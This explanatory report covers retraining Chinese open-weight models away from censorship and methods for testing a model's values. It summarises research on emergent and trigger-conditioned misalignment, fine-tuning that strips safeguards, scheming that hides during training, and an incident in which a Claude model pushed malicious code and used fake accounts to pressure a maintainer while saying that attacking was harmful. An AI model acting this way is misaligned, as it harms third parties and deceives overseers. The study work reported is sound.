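
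### Deleting a habit and installing a value

To refuse a request, a model has to detect that the request is one to refuse, connect that detection to refusing, and write the refusal. Disrupting any of these steps can stop the refusal, so someone who wants to remove the behaviour needs only one intervention that works. But removing it doesn't determine what the model does instead. For example, after Frank ablated Qwen3-8B's political direction, the model mostly made things up.

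A value has to hold across many situations. A model that is honest about Chinese politics should be honest in direct answers, translations, summaries and long agent tasks, and in every language it uses. Suppose there are 20 such situations, and training has a 95 per cent chance of working in each, independently of the others. The chance that it works in all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

But the situations aren't independent. In emergent misalignment, training on examples about code changed a model's advice about marriage. If narrow examples can spread a bad character that far, perhaps they can spread a good one too.

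Wang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning can reverse misalignment, at least on their tests. They started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. The same amount of training on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to the original fault, cut the rate to 0.5 per cent.

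GPT-4o had behaved well before the researchers misaligned it, so the new examples probably restored a character the model already had rather than installing a new value. Wang and colleagues caution that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misaligned behaviour.

Later work suggests that such repairs are also less complete than they look. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests but still give misaligned answers when a prompt asked for the reply as Python code, as in the insecure training data.

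Mixing good examples with bad ones had a similar result. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. A tester who hadn't seen the recipes would have no reason to ask about fishing.

The speed of these repairs is also in doubt. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, misaligned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by training it on risky financial advice. Training on just 40 examples of sound advice then seemed to repair the model, and even to protect it when they trained it on the risky advice again. But the sound answers were longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired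 model again. They studied only one model and tested it mainly on eight questions, but their results show that a superficial difference, such as answer length, can be mistaken for a change in values.

*ContextLift* (2026) reports that when a prompt contained a cue from the bad training data, models gave misaligned answers 11.5 to 22.0 per cent of the time. Training on general safety examples as well reduced this only to between 7.5 and 18.3 per cent. Safety examples that began by describing a situation worked much better, especially when the situation came from the same field as the bad data. Even then, the models still gave bad advice more than 90 per cent of the time when asked directly about the subject of that data. An outsider who doesn't know what a model was trained on can vary the situations in the safety examples, but can't reliably match them to the bad data.

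The contrast between deleting a habit and installing a value still applies, except that a few examples may be enough to bring back a character the model already has. Getting the model to keep that character in situations the trainer hasn't thought of is much harder.

Removing a behaviour also looks easy partly because people hold it to a lower standard. They usually call a removal successful if the refusals stop. Many removals would fail if the model's optimism, confidence and reasoning also had to stay the same.

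### Making a change last

Anyone who receives a repaired model can undo the repair. For example, someone could fine-tune Perplexity's uncensored R1-1776 to censor its answers again. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* states that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can at best make this laborious. Designers often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attacked such defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps (small adjustments of the weights). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats that figure.

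A repaired copy also doesn't replace the flawed original. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It couldn't have done the same for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, because it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore tells developers to assess the whole range of versions other people might make.

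Removing knowledge by filtering the pretraining data lasts longer than training it away afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biology that could be relevant to weapons. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, and they substantially resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on some 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid those defences but didn't restore the filtered knowledge. The filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it.

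Filtering pretraining data probably won't work for values. In other studies, filtering out toxic text did not durably stop models from producing it or from complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs particular documents to learn precise facts, but can pick up a propensity without precise knowledge. If they are right, a developer could use filtering to make a model lastingly ignorant of a branch of biology, but not to make it lastingly fair to Taiwan. An outsider can't use the method on a released model because its pretraining is over.

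Filtering might, however, make censorship last. If a developer removed every account of the Tiananmen protests before pretraining, elicitation techniques would have nothing to recover. Removing every account might be difficult, since filtering has failed for some narrow scientific topics. Even then, users could paste an account into the prompt.

Repairing a model for one's own use is easier, because the repair doesn't have to withstand strangers' attempts to undo it. The newsletter editor can keep running the repaired file. But further fine-tuning can unintentionally undo a repair, so the editor would need to repeat the original tests after every change to the file.

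## Retraining a model toward different values

Anyone who wants a model to give particular answers, and not just stop refusing, has to supply those answers. This usually means choosing a fault to correct, collecting better answers, training the model on them, and testing whether the fault is gone and whether anything else got worse. The best-known example is R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the AI search company Perplexity released in February 2025.

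### The five steps at Perplexity

Perplexity set out to correct R1's censorship of subjects sensitive in China. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity's staff identified about 300 censored subjects and used them to build a multilingual detector. They then used the detector to collect 40,000 user prompts that had drawn censored answers.

Working from a list of censored subjects makes retraining manageable, but it also limits what the retraining can correct. For example, a model that has learned to stress China's achievements whenever the country comes up might do so in an answer about railways, which nobody would put on such a list.

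Perplexity then needed an accurate answer to each prompt, along with the reasoning behind it. The company called this one of its biggest challenges and hasn't disclosed where the answers came from. This step shapes the new model's values more than any other, because training makes the model imitate the answers, including their tone and omissions. For example, two writers could each give a factual account of Taiwan's status, one opening with its elections and the other with its lack of a seat at the United Nations. A model trained on 40,000 answers by either writer would pick up that writer's emphasis.

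Perplexity tested for the fault with more than 1,000 examples in several languages. According to its model page, *R1 1776*, human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. This measure detects such answers better than it detects mistakes. It would miss the error about Qin Yongmin that Naseh and colleagues found, because that answer was neither evasive nor sanitised.

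Perplexity used mathematics and reasoning benchmarks to test whether retraining had damaged the model. The retrained model did about as well as the original, and the company concluded that the model's core reasoning was unharmed. These benchmarks would not reveal a change in the choices a model makes, such as the shift in stock picks that Fafuła found in a model whose refusals had been removed.

### The relapse under compression

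The first serious outside check found a problem that Perplexity's tests had missed. Rager and colleagues ran their search for forbidden topics on the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, both at full precision and quantised to 8 bits. The 8-bit copy refused ten clusters of politically sensitive topics, none of which the full-precision model refused.

When the researchers asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full-precision model produced reasoning about the protests and the crackdown and then described them. The 8-bit copy produced no reasoning and returned an apology for not being able to answer, just as DeepSeek's own model does. The researchers saw similar censorship through Perplexity's paid API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the live service ran the quantised version, although the company had evaluated the full-precision one during development. Customers could get censored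 answers from a model advertised as uncensored until Perplexity fixed the problem, which it had done by 8 April 2025.

Rager and colleagues don't establish why compression brought the censorship back, but rounding is a plausible cause. Fine-tuning often changes each weight only slightly. One common 8-bit format stores each row of weights as whole-number multiples of a fixed step, from −127 to 127. If the largest weight in a row is 0.127, the step is 0.001. A weight that retraining moved from 0.0501 to 0.0503 then rounds to 0.050 both before and after, so the change disappears. Other small changes carry a weight across the border between two steps, and rounding exaggerates them to a full 0.001. The compressed model therefore contains a noisy version of the retraining, and some of its effects may be lost.

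The relapse also suggests that the retraining had hidden the old behaviour without erasing it, because random damage to a model would be unlikely to reproduce DeepSeek's particular pattern of skipping the reasoning and then apologising. The evidence is a count of topics from one model, so it doesn't show how often compression undoes retraining. But Perplexity's page for the full-sized R1 1776 lists 12 quantised versions, and a company that downloads one of them can't rely on tests of the original file.

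### Two repairs of Qwen, graded by their makers

In October 2026, two companies published repaired versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. The news site anoni.net compared them in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Each company evaluated its own models, and anoni.net had found no independent replication by 1 November.

Interpretic AI modified Qwen3.8-27B and tested it in Chinese with the 145 questions that Pan and Xu published. Of the 113 questions that counted as politically sensitive, the original model gave censored answers to 98 and the modified version to 4. A language model graded the answers, but Interpretic doesn't name it on the model page or mention any checks by hand. On the same page, Interpretic describes the method only as a "targeted weight edit" and provides no paper or code.

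Interpretic cautions that a substantive answer isn't necessarily a correct one. This matters for edits to the weights because, after Frank's ablation, Qwen3-8B made up answers that a grader looking only for censorship could have counted as successes. Someone could settle whether Interpretic's 109 uncensored answers are correct by checking them for the key facts, as Pan and Xu did in their own study.

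The other company, Hirundo, sells evaluations and repairs of open-weight models. It retrained Qwen3-Coder, a programming model with 30 billion parameters, using "behavioural unlearning", which is extra training meant to make a model forget one behaviour and keep its other abilities. On the company's own 500-question test, the share of answers counted as censored, biased or propagandistic fell from 46.6 per cent before the retraining to 4.0 per cent after it.

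*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo also looked for political effects in code. The company had the model build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the client named in the standing instructions, then attacked each app with ready-made exploits. Attacks succeeded against 70 per cent of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59 per cent of those for a Chinese one. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 per cent more likely than apps for a neutral client to let any user read everyone's private data. When the instructions also asked for secure code, 74 per cent of the US contractor's apps were still vulnerable, compared with 59 per cent of the neutral client's.

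After the repair, none of the three gaps was statistically significant, but the samples were too small for this to be strong evidence that the gaps had closed. Hirundo built 190 apps for each of the two contractors, so the original gap of 11 percentage points has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way. If the repaired model had a real gap of 5 points, a test this size would miss it about four times in five. Because the gap is uncertain both before and after the repair, even a measured fall from 11 points to zero could be due to chance. Seeing all three gaps close is somewhat better evidence than seeing one close.

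Among Hirundo's other comparisons, only the gap between the US contractor and a neutral client remained significant. Hirundo thinks the repaired model now responds to the type of organisation and no longer to the country. That may be right, since a defence contractor differs from a football fan club in more than its politics. Hirundo chose this task because it showed the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks, so the results may not hold for other code.

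Luria argues that the repair proves the weakness lies in the model's weights and that removing its political alignment removes the weakness. The first claim is easy to accept because Hirundo ran the model itself with no outside filter. To test the second, Hirundo could put another copy of the model through equally heavy unlearning on an unrelated subject, such as sport, and see whether the gaps close in that copy too. Hirundo acknowledges that the study can't show whether anyone put the gaps there deliberately.

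### Confirming a fact and volunteering it

A small repair by a hobbyist who publishes as nbeerbower shows how much the result can depend on the wording of the test. The repair used 492 pairs of answers, half in English and half in Chinese, to retrain Qwen3.6-27B with a method called ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation). Each pair has a preferred answer and a rejected one to the same prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning only makes the preferred answer more likely. ORPO adds a penalty that also pushes the rejected answer down:

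−log(*r* / (1 + *r*)),

where *r* is the odds of the preferred answer divided by the odds of the rejected one. If the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5, the odds are 0.25 and 1, so *r* is 0.25 and the penalty is 1.61. If training swaps the two probabilities, *r* rises to 4 and the penalty drops to 0.22. (In practice, the method uses an average probability per token, because the probability of any whole answer is tiny.)

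The test had 18 prompts that named a sensitive event and four neutral ones, such as "What happened in Beijing during June 1989?" Over five attempts at each prompt, the average number of truthful answers rose from 8.4 to 13.6 out of 18 when the prompt named the event, and only from 0 to 0.6 out of 4 when it was neutral. The retrained model more often confirmed the facts to someone who already knew what to ask, but it still rarely mentioned them otherwise.

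The hobbyist concluded that the training "teaches content, not disposition". Activation steering with a direction built from the same data scored 3.8 out of 4 on the neutral prompts, so the model could have done much better on them. But the test is very small, and training stopped after one of three planned passes through the data because the machine ran short of memory. A longer run might have reduced the difference.

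The hobbyist also tested for damage, and covered refusals better than many company reports do. The model still refused the two requests it was supposed to refuse and still passed three simple tests of writing, arithmetic and code. One political answer got worse. The model told the truth about the Xinjiang camps in three of five attempts, down from all five, though this could be noise. On different runs, this model can answer the same prompt with a whitewash, a refusal or the truth, even at the setting that is supposed to make it always pick the most likely word. A single answer is therefore almost no evidence of whether a repair worked.

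### Retraining Qwen on another model's answers

The best-documented of these repairs is Arete-27B, which the American company Nous Research released in November 2026. Its *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes the model as a version of Qwen3.8-27B "post-trained to reinforce Western values". The company used Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, as the teacher. It trained Arete-27B on about 26 million tokens, going through them twice, without reinforcement learning.

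Nous Research built its test before training. Each of the 803 prompts comes with two to four facts from a source article that a good answer should state. The prompts cover seven areas, including freedom of expression, surveillance, democracy and the environment. An AI judge, Grok 4.7, decides whether an answer states, misses or contradicts each fact, without knowing which model wrote it. The judge separately records whether the answer adopts the Chinese government's account as its own, and must quote the phrase that does so. An answer that merely reports what the Communist Party says doesn't count against the model. Staff graded 25 prompts by hand and revised the judge's instructions three times where its grades differed from theirs.

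| Model | Fact score (0 to 5) | Answers that adopt the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.32 | 22% |
| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| Inkling (the teacher) | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.58 | 0.5% |

One score measures how many of the facts a model states, and the other measures how often it adopts the official account. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, states more of the facts than Arete but adopts the official account far more often. Google's Gemma states fewer facts and hardly ever adopts that account.

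Retraining nearly eliminated the official account from the model's answers but closed only about 40 per cent of the gap to the teacher's fact score. Even that gain may come mostly from replacing slanted answers with ordinary ones, with the rest remaining about as informative as before. A single contradicted fact reduces an answer's fact score to zero. If the 22 per cent of Qwen's answers that adopted the official account had all scored zero, the others must have averaged 2.32/0.78, or about 2.97, which is almost exactly Arete's overall average. This estimate is rough because some slanted answers also stated the facts and scored above zero.

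The test is also narrower than the title implies. In a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Arete-27B* (2026), Park Jung-hwan points out that Nous Research measured whether the model adopts the Chinese government's account and whether it states documented facts. All the prompts concern subjects that the Chinese government censors or explains officially. A model could do well on them without any particular commitment to free expression when a Western government is the censor. The scores are good evidence that the model has lost one set of positions, but much weaker evidence that it has adopted a general set of values in their place.

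All the training and test prompts are in English, as the Korean summary also notes. Interpretic repaired the same Qwen model but tested it on political questions only in Chinese. Models often answer differently in the two languages, so neither result shows how well a repair works in the other language. The models and the questions are public, so an outside group could test this cheaply by giving both models both sets of questions.

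### What survives in products built on Chinese models

The independent evidence is less encouraging than the companies' figures. Ozerov says the original lean "can still creep out" even in the retrained Qwen models that scored better in Vals AI's survey. This is compatible with a large average improvement, because a model can improve on most questions and relapse on a few, and a company's own test is likely to resemble the questions it trained the model for.

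Colville, Yang and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion in *Guided Intelligence*, a report for the China Media Project funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence campaigns. They tested models from ten companies, including Chinese originals and products built on them, and found none completely free of what they call information guidance. This includes refusals and official slogans, as well as subtler patterns such as playing down criticism and stressing good news. None of the retraining attempts they examined had removed it entirely.

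The Japanese company Abeja built a model on Qwen2.5 with grants from Japan's economy ministry. When asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model listed the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials. In one answer it described itself as "developed by Alibaba Cloud" and inclined to support Beijing's official position. It acknowledged Japan's control of the disputed Senkaku Islands when questions used only the Japanese name, but claimed the islands have always been Chinese when questions also included the Chinese name, Diaoyu.

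Colville and colleagues also found that a typing error could bring back the original model's answers. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot built on DeepSeek V3, gave a balanced reply when asked about "the history of Taiwan as its own country". When the researchers typed "it's" instead of "its", it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. They believe the error made the model revert to its earlier training. That is plausible, since the developer's training examples probably contained few such mistakes, but the difference could also be due to chance. The researchers typically asked each question only three times, and the hobbyist's repair showed that a Qwen model's answers can vary widely between identical runs. Asking the question a few hundred times with each spelling would distinguish the two explanations.

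The study is qualitative and doesn't give a failure rate for repairs. It also doesn't always distinguish developers who tried to remove the guidance from those who built a product for another purpose and left the guidance in place. Colville and colleagues blame the cost of retraining and the knowledge of China it requires. They add that European law may discourage retraining, because a company that substantially retrains a model takes on the heavier duties of a provider under the EU's AI Act, while one that uses the model unchanged does not.

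Values can also survive in decisions that users don't see. Many companies use small decision models to judge which requests their AI systems should answer or restrict. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, reports tests by Hirundo on 17 such models built on Qwen. Hirundo wrote 496 pairs of similar requests, one about China and the other about somewhere else, and measured how much more inclined each model was to restrict the one about China. The average gap for Perplexity's main decision model was 16 points on a 100-point scale. Perplexity, which had removed DeepSeek's censorship from R1, was thus distributing a model that was more inclined, on this test, to restrict requests about China.

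Hirundo's patch cut that gap to 4.8 points. Across the models that started with a substantial gap, it cut the gap by 46 to 82 per cent and hardly changed accuracy on a large public benchmark. But the gap didn't close completely in any of these models, and one still had a gap of 9.7 points. Comparing matched pairs is a better test than counting blocked requests, because a model that is strict about everything shows no gap.

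For comparison, Hirundo, again evaluating its own work, reports that the same kind of repair cut censored or slanted answers from a Qwen chat model by 97 per cent, from 89.8 to 2.8 per cent of its test. The two results can't be compared exactly because one measure counts answers that cross a threshold, while the other records any difference in a score. Only the second would detect a small remaining bias, so an auditor has reason to use both.

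### Who chooses the replacement

NurAI's developer, Zetrix, set out to add values as well as remove them. Zetrix calls the chatbot the first language model aligned with Shariah, or Islamic law, and draws on the work of Islamic scholars from across Southeast Asia. It offers NurAI as an alternative to Western and Chinese models, which it says often lack Islamic values.

The retrained model expressed its new values in some answers but not others. When Colville and colleagues asked about Malaysia's and Indonesia's stance on gay rights, the model's answers in Malay and Indonesian told gay people to "turn towards Allah" and reform, while its English answer emphasised the gay community's suffering. But when the researchers wrote as a gay person asking how to protect their rights, the model answered, even in English, that Islam did not permit this.

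When answering questions about China, the model sometimes combined its new values with official Chinese positions. When asked in Malay about supporting Taiwan's democracy, it said this conflicted with an Islamic perspective recognising the One-China principle. It responded to a question about whether Xi Jinping is a dictator by warning against judging people hastily. These answers could be left over from DeepSeek, whose staff gave Zetrix technical help, or they could suit a Malaysian developer whose government recognises the One-China policy. Outsiders can't tell which, because NurAI is closed and they can't compare its weights or training data with DeepSeek's.

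Retraining can remove one government's censorship from a model, but it can also make the model follow another government's line. Colville and colleagues asked a Qwen-based model from a university in the United Arab Emirates about abuses in prisons the UAE ran in Yemen. The model related the facts in English but called the same information unreliable in Arabic. Some models that Indian companies built on DeepSeek refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record.

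Nous Research presents this freedom as a safeguard. It argues that the leading laboratories have similar worldviews, so agents built on their models could all fail in the same way, and that open weights let people make models with other outlooks. This is a good argument for letting many groups retrain models, but Arete is a less convincing example, because training Qwen with an American teacher makes it more like a model that already exists. If many companies chose the same teacher, models would become less varied.

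Users can inspect the choice of replacement values much more easily in some of these cases than in others. Perplexity published the weights of R1 1776 but not the sources of its answers. Interpretic published a modified model but explained almost nothing about its method. Hirundo has released its matched requests, so others can at least dispute which pairs are comparable. Nous Research disclosed the most, releasing its training data, test prompts, required facts, source articles and the judge's instructions.

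Reading all of Arete's training data would take one person roughly 1,300 hours, but a user can search it for Taiwan or Xinjiang in seconds. Someone who objects to an answer in the data can rewrite it and train Qwen again on the corrected set. Users of R1 1776 can object only to the finished model's outputs.

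## Deciding whether a model's values match one's own

A user who has chosen or retrained a model may want to confirm that it shares their values. One bad answer is enough to prove a fault, but saying that the values match is a claim about everything the model does that the user cares about. Before anyone can test that claim, the user has to work out what they care about, which may be the hardest part.

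### Turning values into a test

The newsletter editor in the earlier invented example might begin with "be fair to Taiwan". Two people can agree on that sentence and still grade the same answer differently. A testable version is that the model picks reports on Taiwanese elections as often as reports of similar length and importance on Japanese elections. But this covers less than she meant, because a model could pick the right number of stories and then summarise them badly. She would need many such statements, and even those would not cover everything she meant.

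She must also decide how much each situation counts, because the better match can depend on how she uses the model. Suppose model A conflicts with her values in 2 per cent of its story picks and 20 per cent of its translations, while model B does so in 6 per cent of picks and 4 per cent of translations. If nine tenths of her work is picking stories and the rest is translation, A's overall rate is 3.8 per cent and B's is 5.8, so A is the better match. If she splits the work evenly, A's rate is 11 per cent and B's is 5, so B is the better match.

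Her values can also conflict. She wants accurate reports and she wants to protect people, and these aims conflict when a story names a detained activist's relatives. If she doesn't decide how to handle such cases in advance, whoever grades the answers will have to decide. She can check how consistently she applies her own standard by grading the same 100 answers twice, a week apart. If she changes her mind about ten of them, a gap of three or four points between two models may come from her grading.

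### Whether questionnaires give stable answers

One shortcut is to give the model a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure people's values. A common choice is the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents read descriptions of fictional people and rate how closely each one resembles them. The answers give a score for each of the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, power and hedonism.

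A model's answers to subjective questions can change from one run to the next. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put the same queries to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times each, at a setting that allows little randomness. More than half of the queries on a subjective task got inconsistent answers, while both models were highly consistent on mathematical reasoning. Answers can vary this often even when a model strongly favours one of them. A model that gives its most common answer 87 per cent of the time will give it in all five runs only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). The result is also weak evidence about values, because the subjective task was predicting which emoji belongs with a tweet.

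A more serious problem is that a model's questionnaire answers can be consistent and still not match its behavior elsewhere. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and gpt-oss families. They compared each model's questionnaire scores with its likely replies to 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice columns. Each query had five candidate replies, and ratings from 681 people had already shown which values each reply expressed.

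Song and colleagues calculated the probability that each model would write each reply, rather than asking the models to choose one. They then averaged the logarithms of those probabilities for each value. A model that tends to favour benevolent replies would get a high score for benevolence.

The two methods ranked the ten values quite differently. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the 40-item questionnaire and a 21-item version agreed at 0.74 on average. The replies agreed with the two questionnaires at only 0.31 and 0.28. Agreement between the replies and the longer questionnaire ranged from 0.72 for Qwen2.5-72B to −0.08 for Qwen3-30B. In all eight models, power ranked higher in the replies than in the questionnaire and hedonism ranked lower, but most of the other differences had no common pattern that a user could correct for.

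The questionnaire probably looks stable because models can tell what it measures. When Song and colleagues showed models an item and the definition of a value or trait, the models could tell fairly well whether the two matched (0.69 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect). They scored 0.09 on the realistic replies. The researchers then reworded the items to make their purpose less obvious, for example by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers became much less consistent across items that measure the same trait. On the values questionnaire, the change was smaller and could be due to chance.

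Post-training seems to strengthen this effect. In four models tested before and after instruction tuning, the value an item measured explained 42 per cent of the variation in scores before and 61 per cent after. With the reworded items, it explained about 45 per cent both times. So a developer could make a model look more principled on a questionnaire without making its everyday replies more principled.

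The study also tested assigning the model a persona, such as someone left-wing or over 80, which users might try as a shortcut. The persona shifted questionnaire answers in roughly the direction that surveys find in people of that kind, with an average cosine of 0.60 between the two shifts on the longer questionnaire. For the model's replies, the average cosine was −0.03, which indicates no relation. An editor who tells a model to think like a liberal journalist, and then checks with a questionnaire, could easily be misled about the values in her newsletter.

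Some of the gap may come from the method. A reply's probability depends on its wording and length as well as the values it expresses, and the model might never write any of the five candidates. The gap remained when the researchers corrected for length. But even people's ratings of the replies were only weakly organised by value, so differences in wording could hide that weak pattern in the models' probabilities. However, people's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, so the two methods measure something in common, at least in people.

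### Stated values and actions

A model's choices in realistic situations are closer to what a user wants to know. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) introduced VALACT-15K, a large set of everyday scenarios built around Schwartz's ten values, and compared ten models from different countries and families. Their choices reflected almost identical values, with correlations close to 1.

That result doesn't help anyone choose between the ten models. It also seems to conflict with Ozerov's survey, in which models differed greatly on China, but both can be true because broad categories such as benevolence and power average over the particular subjects on which models disagree. Two models could be equally benevolent in career advice and still answer questions about Taiwan's elections quite differently. A user with a specific concern is therefore better off writing scenarios about it than using a general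 value profile.

Giving a model a scenario can be just another way of asking for its opinion. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) pairs the 40-item questionnaire with a game in which the player divides money between themselves and others. Being generous in the game costs a person money, but a language model has none to lose, so its move may show only what it has learned about how generous people act.

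A model working as an agent can act in ways that contradict what it says. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when staff replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when staff asked the model separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

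A questionnaire would have recorded that second answer and missed the attacks. One scenario with one closed model can't show how often stated values fail to predict actions, but it does show that the failure can be serious. Newer Claude models behaved better in the replays, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement.

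The form of a model's answers can also affect which values it appears to hold. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) inferred models' value preferences from answers of different lengths and in different fields of use, and concluded that findings from short, multiple-choice tests may not carry over to other applications. *STONIC* (2026) examines when ratings, choices and generated text support the same claim about a model's values. To make a similar comparison, the editor could ask the model about Taiwan, count the stories it picks and grade the summaries it writes, and claim a match only if all three support it. If the results conflict, the picks and summaries should count for more because her readers will see them.

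### An invented example with an imperfect grader

Suppose the editor has done this work (all the figures here are invented). She collects 1,000 of the model's picks and summaries and has another language model grade them against her written standard. The grader flags 12 per cent of the answers as conflicting with her values. She knows from earlier checks by hand that the grader flags 90 per cent of true conflicts and passes 95 per cent of answers that don't conflict.

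The 12 per cent includes false alarms and misses some real conflicts. If the true rate is *p*, the grader flags 0.90 of the conflicts and 0.05 of everything else, so

0.12 = 0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives the standard correction:

*p* = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85 ≈ 0.08.

About 82 of the 1,000 answers conflict with her values. The 120 answers the grader flagged consist of 74 of these and 46 that don't conflict.

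With 1,000 independent answers, the 95 per cent interval for the rate runs from about 6 to 11 per cent. That calculation treats the grader's accuracy as known exactly, but the editor measured it on a sample. If she checked 200 true conflicts and 200 sound answers, the interval widens to between 4 and 12 per cent. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the sound answers, which are so common that a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the result a great deal.

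The editor might do better without the grader. If she graded 400 randomly chosen answers herself, her margin of error would be a little under three points either way, compared with about four for the corrected estimate. The correction saves effort only if she can reuse the grader's error rates for many batches or many models. But those rates may change from one model to the next, and in Frank's check of two model graders, both reported evasion far more often than people did. If the grader flagged fewer than 5 per cent of answers, the corrected rate would fall below zero, which would suggest that the old error rates might no longer fit.

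Even a precise figure would describe only the kind of work she sampled. It wouldn't cover translations if she tested only summaries, or a subject that enters the news next year. Her sample could also miss conflicts that are too rare to appear in 1,000 answers (the 3/*n* bound), that need a trigger, or that disappear when the model detects that it is being tested.

The figure also weights all conflicts equally, so she has to read them to judge whether the rate is acceptable. A rate of 8 per cent might be acceptable if the conflicts were clumsy adjectives, but not if they were invented quotations.

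### Tracing answers to training text

The training data is the most direct evidence outside the weights that would narrow these gaps. For the Allen Institute for AI's fully open OLMo models, a tool called OLMoTrace finds runs of words in a model's answer that appear verbatim in the training data and shows the documents that contain them.

If an OLMo model wrote that Taiwan has always been part of China, the editor could check whether those words appear in training documents from state media, in an encyclopedia that quotes Beijing's position, or both. That would help her guess what else the model learned from the same sources. With an ordinary open-weight model such as Qwen, she could only search public datasets, as Waight and colleagues did.

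An exact match shows that the text was available to the model, but not that it caused the answer. The model may have learned the position from many paraphrases that the tool doesn't match. Tracing also does little to reveal omissions. If a model leaves out election reports, its answer contains no words about them to trace.

Outsiders can better test what caused a model's values if the model is fully open, because they can change the training data and retrain it, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology data. Few users could afford to do this, and a fully open model may also be less capable. Lambert's May 2025 post on Interconnects put his own team's OLMo in a middle tier, below Qwen and DeepSeek.

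### Assessing the training run

A model's tendencies may also be harder to detect once training is finished. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues this about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. Apollo Research argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for investigators to predict what it would do in other circumstances. An earlier version of the model may not yet meet both conditions, so a tendency to scheme could be visible halfway through training and hidden by the end.

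Apollo Research proposes three kinds of assessment, which need increasingly varied records:

- **Checkpoint evaluations** test copies saved during training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and return the results, or let the evaluators question the copies themselves, which is more useful because they can follow up on what they find.
- **Data inspections** examine the training examples, the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and what the model did in them. They can show whether training actually rewarded a bad behaviour, and whether one faulty dataset or a pressure across hundreds of tasks produced it.
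- **Process reviews** cover the developer's decisions. If staff saw alarming reasoning and responded by training on nicer-looking reasoning, and did so repeatedly, they may have taught the model to hide the problem.

Data inspections may be the most informative for a user concerned about values. They could help explain the upload that Cohere caught and show whether a political slant came from examples written to produce it.

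Apollo Research reports no results from this proposal and says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. It also intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the demand for them. The proposal addresses developers of the most advanced models, who would have to let outsiders see valuable secrets. With OLMo, outsiders can already do part of the work without asking permission, as Reblitz-Richardson did. But the published checkpoints and data don't show why the developers made each decision, so a process review would still need their records.

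### Checking which weights a service runs

An audit is useful only if the user gets the model that the auditors examined. People who run the weights themselves can compare the file's checksum, a short string computed from its contents, with the one in the audit. Customers of a hosted service have no file to check. Perplexity's customers received censored answers because the service ran a quantised copy of R1 1776 rather than the version the company had tested.

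Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that gives cryptographic proof of which weights produced a response. The provider first publishes a commitment, a value that ties it to one set of weights. It then sends a response with a zkSNARK, a proof that those weights produced the response. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. For an open-weight model, an auditor could compute the commitment from the public file, so the proof would show that the response came from the exact file outsiders had examined.

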